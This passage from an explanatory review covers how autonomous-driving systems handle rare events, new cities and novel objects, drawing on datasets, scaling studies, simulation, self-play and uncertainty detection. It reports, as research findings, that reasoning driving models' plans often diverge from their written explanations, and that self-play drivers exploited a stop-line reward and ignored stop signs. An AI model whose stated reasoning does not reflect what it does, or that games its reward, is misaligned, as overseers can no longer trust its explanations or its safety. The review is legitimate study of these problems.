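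Stoler and colleagues then added small modules that the network could combine in different ways, and trained it to estimate how difficult each case was. They report that this reduced the gaps to 2.8 and 11.5 per cent, but these figures compare the improved network's errors on new pairings with the original network's errors on familiar ones. Compared with its own errors on familiar pairings, the improved network's closed-world gap was about 7 per cent, wider than the original 5.0, because the changes helped more with familiar pairings than with new ones. Its open-world gap narrowed to about 13 per cent.

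These figures are all average forecasting errors. An extra 36 centimetres of error after eight seconds is usually harmless, but the same average could come from many good forecasts and a few that miss a cyclist's turn entirely. Only a closed-loop test could show whether a car using these forecasts would crash more often.

### Waymo's collection of rare events

Most public recordings show ordinary driving, so Waymo released a set of 4,021 unusual scenes from its own logs, each 20 seconds long. To find them, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025, *WOD-E2E*) wrote criteria for categories such as road works, cyclists losing control, animals or debris on the road, and emergency vehicles blocking the way. They used software to search the logs for matching scenes, and Google's Gemini model to find unusual objects. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, this search picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept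 about 30 per cent of what it found, or about 0.03 per cent of the driving sampled.

A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet about three such miles. These scenes are uncommon, like a loose dog on the road, but few of them would be new to an experienced driver. The 2,037 training scenes and 1,505 test scenes also come from the same categories, so the dataset tests whether a system can handle uncommon events after training on similar ones. Most of the events are ones that somebody had thought to search for.

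The scoring method avoids some problems of comparing a plan with a single human path. For each scene, human raters choose the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. A forecasting model proposes up to 64 paths from that moment, software narrows these to about a dozen varied ones, and raters choose three to grade. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a serious fault, such as a near miss, a late reaction or a broken traffic law, and 1 point for a minor fault, such as needless braking. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible, and at least one of the three must do so.

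The system under test then produces its own five-second plan. If the plan stays close enough to a graded path, it earns that path's grade, $s$. If it strays further, its score becomes

$$s\times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the graded path divided by the permitted distance, using whichever of the forward and sideways ratios is larger. For a fast-moving car, the permitted sideways distance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. A plan that is 1.5 metres to the side of a path graded 10 after three seconds therefore scores $10\times0.1^{0.5}$, or 3.2. If the plan is back within the permitted distance after five seconds, it scores 10 there, and the two scores average 6.6. The scorer uses the most favourable of the three graded paths and raises any result below 4 to 4.

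Because of that minimum, scores can only range from 4 to 10. A plan gets 4 if it turns right when all three graded paths turn left, or if it exactly follows a path the raters graded 2 for being dangerous. It may also get 4 for following a sensible path that nobody graded.

*NativeDrive* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best planner scored 7.86 on the test scenes, the highest among the systems it lists that use no reinforcement learning. Poutine, a 2025 system, scored 7.99 after reinforcement learning that used this same score as a reward. A simplified Waymo baseline scored 7.53. On a different part of the dataset, the *NativeDrive* planner scored 7.95, and the paths that the human drivers took scored 8.13.

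An average score doesn't show how often a planner fails, so these numbers don't establish that learned planners now handle rare events almost as well as people. An average of 7.86 could come from a planner that scores about 8 in nearly every scene, or from one that scores 10 in 64 per cent of scenes and 4 in the other 36 per cent. The second planner would go badly wrong, or at least choose something nobody graded, in over a third of rare events. The human average is also hard to interpret, since a driver who did something reasonable but ungraded would lose points too.

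The test is still open-loop, which Xu and colleagues chose because simulating camera images realistically would have taken too much computing power. The ratings still improve on measuring only distance from the human path. Among 19 systems submitted to Waymo's public challenge, closeness to the human path was only weakly related to the raters' score, and one of the systems that matched human driving most closely had one of the lower scores.

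Training on rare scenes seems to help a little. In an internal Waymo test, training a simple planner on the 2,000 released rare scenes raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving it more camera views helped about as much, adding another 0.08, and letting it sample several plans added 0.09. Other developers hope to produce rare scenes artificially instead of waiting for them to occur.

### Driving in another city

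In a new city, each event may be ordinary, but the road layout and the habits of other drivers differ from those in the training data. The best published test of this among the planners discussed here comes from Zheng and colleagues, who trained their planner in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested it in Boston, where traffic keeps right. They compared their planner, which combined imitation and reinforcement learning, with one trained only by imitation.

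| Planner | Path error, both cities in training | Path error, Singapore to Boston | Collisions, both cities in training | Collisions, Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.66 m | 0.93 m | 0.22% | about 0.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.63 m | 0.70 m | 0.18% | 0.22% |

The imitation planner's collision rate roughly tripled in the new city, while the reinforcement learning planner's hardly changed. Their rates were almost equal on familiar streets, so a test there would not have revealed the difference. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reinforcement learning planner's better result to its exploration of actions that the human drivers did not take.

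Two things weaken the comparison. Training in Singapore alone means training on fewer recordings, so having less data may explain some of the imitation planner's decline. The test was also open-loop, so it could not reveal failures such as the stalling that Codevilla and colleagues found in a new simulated town.

Waymo's collection of rare events also includes cities that appear only in the test scenes. A system's overall score combines familiar and unfamiliar cities, and Xu and colleagues removed the city names, so the score alone doesn't measure how well a system handles new cities.

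Companies claim bigger leaps with less evidence. Tesla says it launched in China with no Chinese data. This claim is unverified, but if true, it would be more impressive than the Boston test because it involves cars on real roads in another country. Waymo or Wayve's expansion to another city does not by itself show projection, because the company may first record local driving, update its maps and retrain its software. Outsiders would need to know how the cars performed before that local training, on routes chosen in advance, and how much human help they needed.

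### What more data improves

Waymo has published an unusually large study of how driving models improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles in places such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Their networks predicted the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once from five seconds of traffic. The inputs were road layouts, traffic lights and the positions of road users, not camera images.

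The researchers trained 84 networks of different sizes with seven different amounts of computing. The main measure was cross-entropy loss, which is low when a network gives high probability to what the road users actually did. The lowest loss at each amount of computing, $C$, fitted

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty$$

with $b$ negative. The first term shrinks steadily as computing grows, and $L_\infty$ is a level below which the loss would never fall. To use additional computing well, developers have to enlarge the network and its training data together. The best network size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$. Ten times the computing therefore calls for a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

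Part of $L_\infty$ may come from true unpredictability, since nobody can be sure whether a pedestrian will cross. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from their set-up instead, including the limited dataset, overlapping examples and how little detail the network received about each scene. If so, richer data could lower it.

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo also adapted the networks to drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or got much further or much less far along the route than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computing grew. This can be true even though Dauner and colleagues found that open-loop success could come at the expense of driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared different designs, whereas theirs compared larger and smaller versions of one design. A better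 open-loop score may be a good sign when only the scale has changed, but a poor guide when choosing between different kinds of planner. The Waymo team also cautions that its experiments cover too narrow a range of computing to establish a law for simulated driving.

The study supports the view that more data and computing make a learned driver better overall. It provides much less evidence about novel situations because it gives no separate score for rare events. The loss is an average over all predicted movements, and the simulated runs, although chosen to be interesting and varied, also produced a single count of failures.

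A network's average loss can fall a great deal even if the network gets no better at handling rare events. Suppose rare events make up 0.03 per cent of driving, and the network's loss is 1 on ordinary driving and 10 on rare events. The average loss is then 1.0027. Halving the loss on rare events lowers the average by only 0.15 per cent, which is easy to miss. If the loss on ordinary driving falls by a tenth while the loss on rare events doubles, the average still improves by almost 10 per cent.

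The content of the extra data therefore matters as well as the amount. Baniodeh and colleagues note that ordinary behaviour such as driving straight dominates their recordings, and suggest that this is one reason driving models need so much more data for their size than language models do. They also cite a 2024 study by a different Zheng and colleagues, which used 30,000 hours of driving and found that performance rose with the amount of data and improved significantly further when the share of rare scenarios was increased.

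Companies may also be able to learn from drivers they don't employ. The Waymo researchers trained some networks only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. The networks did reasonably well, and ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's own staff. This is a modest case of projection from one set of drivers to another, although all the recordings came from Waymo's cars on the same streets. Data collected this way would still consist mostly of ordinary driving.

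### How many kinds of event are still missing?

A company can estimate how often it will meet a new kind of event without knowing what the event will be. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Suppose a fleet has logged $N$ anomalies and sorted them into types, and $N_1$ of the anomalies belong to types that occur exactly once in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next anomaly belongs to an unseen type is

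$$\hat P_{\text{new}}=\frac{N_1}{N}$$

If 1,200 of 10,000 logged anomalies are of a type seen exactly once, the estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a type not in the log is 1,200/10,000, or 12 per cent.

To see why this works, imagine taking one anomaly out of the log and asking whether any of the other 9,999 is of the same type. For the 1,200 single cases the answer is no, so each of them would have been new if it had arrived last. For the other 8,800 the answer is yes. If the order of arrival doesn't matter, the next anomaly should be new about as often as one taken out at random. In symbols, if type $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

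$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_1}{N}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

Each term on the right is the chance that an anomaly is of type $i$ and that none of the other $N-1$ anomalies is. With 10,000 anomalies, the typical random error in the estimate is at most about one percentage point.

The estimate assumes that anomalies are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Fifty reports of one flood are not independent, and moving to a city with snow or encountering a new kind of scooter changes the distribution. The estimate also assumes that the fleet's software detects anomalies. If the software records an unfamiliar object as an ordinary car, that object never enters the log, and the estimate will probably be too low.

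The company also has to decide what counts as a type. If it puts all animals in one group and all fallen loads in another, single cases may drop from 1,200 to 300 and the estimate to 3 per cent. If it records breed, colour and direction of travel, nearly every anomaly becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. The formula can't determine which grouping is right, for the same reason that past cases alone can't determine which resemblances matter in Goodman's riddle.

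Even with a good grouping, the 12 per cent is a share of anomalies, not of miles or crashes. If the fleet logs one anomaly every 1,000 miles, it meets a new type about every 8,300 miles. Some new types will be harmless and others deadly, and the estimate does not distinguish them. It partly answers the weak claim, that nobody can tell in advance where a car will fail. Engineers can estimate how often new types will appear, but not what they will be or which ones the car will handle badly.

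### Why the tail can outlast the fleet

More driving gradually reduces the share of unseen types, but the speed depends on how the rare events are distributed. Suppose that the most common type of anomaly has rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on, and that a type's frequency is proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. For large logs, the chance that the next anomaly is new then falls roughly as

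$$N^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$$

Halving that chance takes about four times as many logged anomalies with $\alpha=2$, eight times as many with $\alpha=1.5$, and sixty-four times as many with $\alpha=1.2$. A fleet with $\alpha=1.2$ that starts at 12 per cent with 10,000 anomalies would need around 640,000 in total to reach 6 per cent. Nobody knows the right value of $\alpha$ for roads in general, and it depends on how people sort the events into types.

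Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used this kind of reasoning in 2018 to criticise a common way of developing self-driving cars, in which engineers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. The method works if a few kinds of surprise cause most of the trouble. It may never make the car safe enough if surprises have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share come from a huge number of extremely rare kinds.

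Two invented fleets illustrate the difference. Both initially meet one surprise every 100,000 miles, and both permanently fix each kind after meeting it once. The first fleet faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million miles. After ten million miles, it has almost certainly met and fixed them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in ten billion miles. After the same distance, it has met and fixed only about 100 kinds, nearly all of them met just once, and its rate of surprises has fallen by about 0.1 per cent. Early in testing, the fleets would look much the same because they would meet surprises at the same rate. Their logs would soon differ, with repeats filling the first and single cases filling the second, which is what the Good–Turing estimate measures.

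Koopman's argument is persuasive against a developer who plans to fix surprises one at a time, but weaker against a system that generalises, because many unseen types of surprise call for the same response. A car can brake for a mattress or a wardrobe without having encountered each of them. If learning to brake for one large object also prepares the car for others, the second fleet fixes thousands of types at once.

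Engineers can also apply the Good–Turing estimate to anomalies sorted by the response they need instead of by their cause. Suppose that only 60 of the 10,000 logged anomalies needed a response that no other anomaly did. The estimated chance that the next anomaly will need a new response is then 0.6 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for a new type of cause. A developer who can show that the car reliably chooses the shared responses can answer most of the concern about the heavy tail of rare causes.

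The car still has to recognise that the familiar response applies, and Gerstenecker and colleagues' results give reason for caution. Their new scenarios included crossing animals and fully blocked roads, where the familiar action of stopping is correct, but success across all the new scenarios still fell by more than a fifth. Some new events also call for a different response. Braking is right for the mattress, but a car that stops on a railway crossing because it doesn't recognise something on the far side is worse off.

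## Can language models, written reasoning and simulation supply what driving records lack?

A fleet can drive for years without recording a runaway parade balloon or an officer stopping traffic at a green light. Developers therefore also train driving systems on material that no car recorded. Some start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, others have the system practise in simulation, and Waymo does both. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and developers can repeat any event a million times.

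### From web text to a driving path

A vision-language-action model is a network that first learns from images and text and then learns to output actions, such as a path for a car. Waymo's EMMA was a forerunner. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, EMMA adapted a language model that accepts images so that it could interpret road scenes and predict paths, which it wrote as text. Nvidia considers text a poor medium for paths because producing positions one piece at a time is slow and ignores how a car can physically move. Its own model, Alpamayo, writes out its reasoning but uses a separate decoder to produce the path.

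For each plan, Alpamayo goes through three steps:

1. It takes in the last two seconds of camera video, the car's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction. Nvidia's experiments used two forward-facing cameras.
2. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, for example that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers.
3. The decoder turns the video, the motion and the explanation into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. A simple formula for vehicle motion converts these into a path of about six seconds.

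This takes 99 milliseconds on Nvidia's hardware, including 70 to write the explanation. The decoder has access to the video as well as the explanation, so the design doesn't force the car to do what the explanation describes.

Nvidia began with Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that it had trained further on 3.7 million questions and answers meant to teach physical common sense. Nvidia then trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries to predict the paths of human drivers. After that, the model learned to imitate written explanations attached to 700,000 video clips. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for good explanations, for driving that matched them, and for smooth, collision-free paths close to the human driver's.

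Explanations in earlier driving datasets were often vague, or cited things that happened only later in the video. Nvidia's labellers therefore had to name causes visible in the two seconds before the driver acted. They also had to choose the driver's decision from a list of 15, such as yielding, changing lane or pulling over, with at most one for speed and one for steering. People verified roughly a tenth of the explanations, and language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. Because the list of causes is open, an explanation can mention an object that no engineer anticipated. But the 15 decisions do not include reversing, so the explanations cannot describe a driver backing up to let a fire engine out.

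Nvidia measured what the explanations contributed by comparing Alpamayo with a version trained on the same clips without the explanations. The path errors below are for the best of six proposed paths.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Left the road in simulation | 17% | 11% |
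| Close encounter in simulation | 4% | 3% |
| Distance between at-fault incidents in simulation | 0.86 km | 0.87 km |

The improvement was largest in difficult scenes, where explanations ought to help most. The simulated results are weaker evidence, because there were only 75 scenarios and the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. The drop in close encounters amounts to about one scenario, well within the margin of error. Nvidia tested the model in areas it had kept out of training, so the results are some evidence that the model can project to new places. But both versions of the model had the same pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much the web material helped. A test car also drove through city streets without human intervention, although the example in the paper is an ordinary stop at a red light.

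When Nvidia used reinforcement learning to reward only the quality of the model's explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the car's planned driving fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for consistency with the planned driving raised that share to 85 per cent, and a further reward for safety reduced the rate of close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent.

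### Do the models do what they write?

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests how such models handle uncommon scenes and whether they act on their own reasoning. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded in south-west Germany over two years. The scenes include road closures, accidents, road works, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Many of these conditions are rare in older public datasets but familiar to experienced drivers, so the dataset is a better test of uncommon driving than of events nobody foresaw.

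Wagner and colleagues gave each scene three reference paths and marked each path by its type: 10 for driving like an expert, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. If a plan is close to one of the better paths, its multi-maneuver score is

$$s\times m$$

where $m$ is the mark of the most similar reference path and $s$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1. A plan with a similarity of 0.75 to a wrong-speed path scores $0.75\times7=5.25$. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5, and any plan can lose up to two points for being jerky or roundabout.

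The test is open-loop, but Wagner and colleagues checked the score against closed-loop results from another benchmark. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for path error, which is negative because smaller errors are better. The new score therefore predicts closed-loop results better than path error does, but it leaves about two thirds of their variation unexplained.

The table gives average results for the driving models and for three general-purpose models. The last column shows how often a planned path matched every steering and speed action in the model's written reasoning.

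| Model | Kind | Score | Path error | Followed all its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | end-to-end driving | 3.29 | 10.90 m | – |
| DMAD | end-to-end driving | 3.52 | 10.04 m | – |
| Epona | driving world model | 2.74 | 17.67 m | – |
| AutoVLA | reasoning, driving | 3.13 | 22.12 m | 29% |
| OneVL | reasoning, driving | 3.91 | 3.70 m | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | reasoning, driving | 4.69 | 3.30 m | 16% |
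| Alpamayo 2 | reasoning, driving | 5.06 | 2.51 m | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | general-purpose | 4.05 | 4.01 m | 39% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general-purpose | 4.18 | 4.31 m | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | general-purpose | 3.57 | 8.36 m | 30% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to these scenes, though still poorly. The average scores mostly support this, but AutoVLA did worse than UniAD and DMAD, which write no reasoning. Five of the seven driving models, including both versions of Alpamayo, also had a median score of 3.5, which is the score for a plan that resembles none of the reference paths.

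The general-purpose models provide the more interesting evidence for pretraining because they had no special training in driving. They received only one forward image, the car's recent path and an instruction, yet all three scored higher on average than UniAD and DMAD. Some of what they had learned elsewhere evidently carried over. But some of their success may come from continuing the car's recent motion, which can score well in an open-loop test.

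The models' plans often departed from their written reasoning. Of the ten reasoning models in the study, the most consistent followed everything it had written in only half of the scenes. Alpamayo 2 planned best of all but followed all its reasoning in just 14 per cent. Nvidia reported a much higher figure, 85 per cent, for the first Alpamayo, partly because it used a different measure. Nvidia checked whether the path fitted the intention in the explanation, while Wagner and colleagues looked for four separate actions over five seconds.

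When a model's written reasoning and its plan disagreed, the reasoning was usually better. Wagner and colleagues fed the written actions into a simple model of a car's motion, and scores rose for eight of the ten driving models. AutoVLA's written action was better than its plan in 86 per cent of the cases where the two disagreed. The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions, as their plans were usually better than their written actions.

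Further tests showed that Alpamayo's plans depend little on its explanations. Hiding the explanation from the path decoder changed Alpamayo 2's score from 5.06 to 5.10, which is within the variation between runs. Turning the explanations into nonsense lowered the scores only moderately. A sensible written reason is therefore only weak evidence that a car acted on it. Alpamayo's lead over the other models also cannot come from the words it writes while driving. It may come from pretraining, from the amount of driving data, or from having learned to explain. Nvidia's finding that explanations improved planning fits the last possibility, because learning to name causes could improve how a network represents a scene even if its plans don't later depend on the words.

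### Driving among copies of itself

A system can also learn without human driving to imitate. In self-play, it practises among copies of itself, each rewarded for its own progress and penalised for its own mistakes. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the appeal is that the surrounding traffic improves along with the system, so the situations become harder without anyone designing them.

Apple's GigaFlow (2025) did this on a very large scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that GigaFlow covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (about a billion miles) in ten days of training. That is about five times the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. A single network controlled the cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

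If every copy wanted the same things, a car would meet only one style of driving. GigaFlow avoided this by varying the rewards. In simplified form, road user $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,r_k$$

where each $r_k$ measures something such as progress or comfort, and the weights $w_{ik}$ differ from one road user to another. A car with a large weight on progress and a small one on comfort will tend to drive aggressively, so the others learn to deal with aggressive drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits this method with producing robust drivers that handle varied traffic.

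Plain self-play is less successful. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports an experiment that trained planners through 100 billion steps of self-play. With a simple reward, the planners almost never caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but they caused more when the other cars followed the hand-written IDM rule. A more complex reward widened the difference. The planners had learned to drive with cars that behaved as they did, and more training did not remove that dependence.

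A team hoping to use self-play on real streets in Tartu, Estonia, had similar trouble. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes drivers trained only on a map of Tartu, with no human data. They negotiated junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they also exploited how the reward treated stop lines at traffic lights, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. They did worse than GigaFlow on two standard simulators.

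*SPACeR* (2025) argues that such departures from human behaviour are one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because people may be unable to coordinate with drivers they can't predict. It therefore rewards the system for resembling a model of human driving. *TerraZero* argues that a related method, which penalises departures from recorded driving, keeps the system close to the recordings and limits what it can discover. To get behaviour that human drivers will recognise, developers thus have to give up some of the variety that makes self-play useful.

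### Generated scenes and deliberate attacks

Other simulators start from recordings. AlpaSim, which Nvidia used to test Alpamayo, reconstructs a recorded street so that the car can see it from new positions. The reconstruction is less reliable far from the original path, so Nvidia ignored incidents where the car strayed more than four metres from that path. A generative world model can produce a scene without reconstructing a particular recording. Waymo presented one in 2026 that generates events its cars have not recorded.

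A realistic image of such an event isn't enough to train a driving system, because the model must also correctly predict the results of the car's actions. Zheng and colleagues described the risk that a world model will make poor choices look good, and this risk is greatest for events with no recording to check the prediction against.

Liu and colleagues' OpenLongTail takes a more cautious approach, adding missing camera views to footage of real events instead of inventing new events. They used this footage to further train the first Alpamayo, so the high collision rate before that training was a reasoning model's. The model's average driving score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, close to the 0.764 it reached with real footage from all the cameras. As with collisions, most of the gain came from ordinary recordings chosen at random, which alone raised the score to 0.716. This suggests that most of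 the model's problems were not specific to rare events.

When Liu and colleagues added generated scenes based on Waymo's collection of rare events, the model handled cyclists, road works and uncommon vehicles better, but its score at complex junctions fell from 0.747 to 0.699. They attribute the drop to the Waymo footage having too few junctions where people or traffic cones directed the cars.

Adversarial training searches for the situations a driver currently handles badly. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a method called ADV-0 trains two opponents in turn. The defender drives the car and tries to maximise its total reward $J$, while the attacker controls other traffic and tries to minimise it. The ideal attacker chooses a movement $Y$ with probability

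$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{prior}}(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

Here $P_{\text{prior}}$ comes from a model of ordinary traffic, and $J(Y)$ is the reward the defender would get if the other vehicle moved that way. The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the attacker favours harmful movements.

Suppose a neighbouring car stays in its lane 90 per cent of the time, cuts in with plenty of room 9 per cent of the time and cuts in dangerously close 1 per cent of the time. If the defender's rewards in these cases are 50, 45 and 30 and $\tau$ is 5, the attacker chooses these movements 53, 14 and 32 per cent of the time. The dangerous cut-in is then 32 times as common. As the defender learns to handle it, the defender's reward there rises and the attacker chooses other movements more often.

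The researchers tested ADV-0 in simulation on scenes from Waymo recordings, using six learning algorithms and five kinds of traffic. Cars trained this way crashed in 24 per cent of runs on average, compared with 32 per cent for cars trained on replayed recordings. Against hand-written attacks not used in training, the rates were 22 and 31 per cent. In ordinary replayed traffic they were 16 and 21 per cent, so practising against attacks did not make the cars worse at normal driving. These results support the training method, but a car that crashes in 16 per cent of ordinary scenes is still far from fit for the road, and the tests provide little evidence about the safety of a finished system.

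### What a simulator can add

An obvious objection is that a simulator contains only what its makers or its training data put there. *TerraZero* calls hand-made scenarios "inevitably incomplete". GigaFlow used artificial maps, and its pedestrians obeyed the same equations of motion as its cars, as *SHRED* (2026) points out. Those equations describe steered wheels, so a simulated pedestrian could not step sideways off the kerb, and more practice would not expose the cars to that movement.

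Defenders of simulation reply that a simulator can produce cases its makers didn't list. The makers supply roads, vehicles and laws of motion, and the cases follow from how these interact. Once an engineer specifies how tyres grip wet asphalt, for example, the simulator can calculate a skid that nobody has recorded. Similarly, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that self-play between simulated cars produces many dangerous encounters that are extremely rare in records of human driving.

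This is a good reply only where the simulator has the right ingredients. Self-play could continue for a billion more kilometres without revealing that a raised palm means stop, because that is a human convention and does not follow from the laws of motion. Similarly, if ADV-0's model of ordinary traffic gives a movement zero probability, the formula does too, however dangerous the movement would be.

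The theory behind ADV-0 includes a guarantee about real roads:

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

$J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{adv}}$ are the car's expected rewards in real traffic and against the attacker. $V_{\max}$ is the highest value a situation can have, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $D$ measures how far the attacker has moved from the model of ordinary traffic. The guarantee assumes that real traffic stays close to that model, which the critics doubt. It is also very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction is about $140\,V_{\max}$, so even a $D$ of 0.0001 subtracts more than $V_{\max}$.

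### Which kinds of novelty each approach reaches

The table applies both approaches to the five versions of the crossroads. It describes what each approach could contribute in principle, because none of these studies tested all five versions.

| New situation | Pretraining on images and text | Simulated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Loose dog: rare but recorded | Can help, because pictures of dogs are plentiful | Can repeat the event as often as needed |
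| Broken-down bus, passengers in the road, cyclist on the wrong side: new combination | Can help identify the parts and how they are related | Well suited, if the simulator contains all the parts |
| Parade balloon: unseen object | Can supply knowledge missing from driving records | Can teach the car to avoid large moving objects in general |
| Officer at a green light: misleading cue | Can supply the rule that officers outrank signals | Works only if somebody includes officers and rewards obedience |
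| Another city: different frequencies | Can help with unfamiliar vehicles and signs | Can vary streets and driving styles, but cannot discover local habits |

The case for simulation is strongest for new combinations, since a simulator can rearrange familiar parts in ways that no fleet has recorded. But the results with IDM traffic are a reason for caution about new cities. If a car that trained only among its own copies has more collisions when other cars keep their distance differently, it may also struggle with other unfamiliar driving habits.

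Pretraining has a clear advantage when an officer is stopping traffic at a green light, because people have written down what officers' signals mean. But it is difficult to make that knowledge affect the driving. A model might write that it should stop for the officer and still plan a path through the junction. Many of the models in Wagner and colleagues' study showed this kind of mismatch between words and plans. Developers could try to correct it by adding officers to a simulator and penalising the car whenever it disobeyed one, but only if they had anticipated that the car might encounter an officer.

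## Can a car tell that a situation is new and respond safely?

A car that has never encountered a runaway parade balloon may predict the balloon's movement badly and still hurt nobody, as long as it recognises that the prediction is unreliable and slows down. This is less demanding than predicting the movement correctly.

Suppose that driving on does harm $H$ if the car's prediction is wrong, that stopping costs $C$ whether or not it is wrong, and that the prediction is wrong with probability $p$. The car should then stop whenever

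$$pH>C$$

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop when $p$ is above one in a thousand. It can apply this rule without identifying the balloon, but it needs a reasonably accurate estimate of $p$, and stopping has to be as safe and cause as little disruption as the rule assumes.

### Scores for unfamiliarity

A network's confidence is a poor estimate of $p$. A classifier whose only classes are car, bus, cyclist and pedestrian divides 100 per cent among those four, leaving nothing for "none of these". Many networks that choose between two classes compute a score $z$ and convert it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score of 2 gives 88 per cent, 4 gives 98 per cent and 10 gives 99.995 per cent. If an unfamiliar object has some feature to a more extreme degree than anything in the training data, its score may be higher, so the network can be more confident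 about it than about a familiar object.

Density scores use a second model, which learns how probable each input is under the training distribution and flags improbable ones. This method can miss unusual inputs, because the most probable inputs are not always typical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin, because normal sequences contain about 600 heads. Similarly, a density model can rate a blank, smooth image as more probable than a busy street, although a car's camera almost never records a blank image.

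Reconstruction scores come from a network that compresses each image and rebuilds it. A network trained on ordinary roads should rebuild them well and strange objects badly, so a large error suggests something new. However, it may rebuild a strange object well if the object has simple shapes and colours, or rebuild familiar leaves badly because they are intricate. Engineers often want to know which part of the scene is unfamiliar. Segmentation networks label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, and some versions mark the pixels that fit no known label. The car can then steer round whatever is in that part of the image and still use the rest.

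An ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points, and often from different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where the data tightly constrain them, but may differ elsewhere. Comparing the predictions helps to separate doubt about an unpredictable event from doubt due to gaps in what the networks have learned. If every network gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 50 per cent chance of crossing, the scene may be familiar and the pedestrian hard to predict. If one network gives a 5 per cent chance and another 95, the networks have probably not learned enough about such scenes.

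Whichever score a car uses, its developers have to set the level at which it raises an alarm. A common measure of a detector is the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags when it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Suppose that share is 5 per cent and one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In 10,000 moments, the detector would raise about 500 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so about one alarm in 530 would be real. A car that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. Developers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row, which delays its response to a real surprise, or respond more mildly, for instance by slowing down, which weakens it.

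### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble to plan as well as to raise alarms. Each network $q_k$ learned from recordings how likely an expert driver would be to follow a path $y$ in a scene $x$. Their method, robust imitative planning, comes in two versions. The cautious one judges each path by the network that likes it least:

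$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;\min_k\;\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

The other takes the average of the networks' scores. In both, a further term favours paths that lead towards the destination.

Here is an example with invented scores, in which something unfamiliar lies ahead and higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −8 | −7 | −8 | −5.3 |
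| Swerve right | −9 | −1 | −6 | −9 | −5.3 |
| Slow down in lane | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.7 |

A car using only the first network would swerve left, and one using only the second would swerve right. Both versions of the method make the car slow down, because no network rates that poorly. The car therefore acts reasonably even though its networks make different predictions about what an expert would do.

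To detect distribution shift, Filos and colleagues measured the disagreement about a path:

$$u(y)=\operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big]$$

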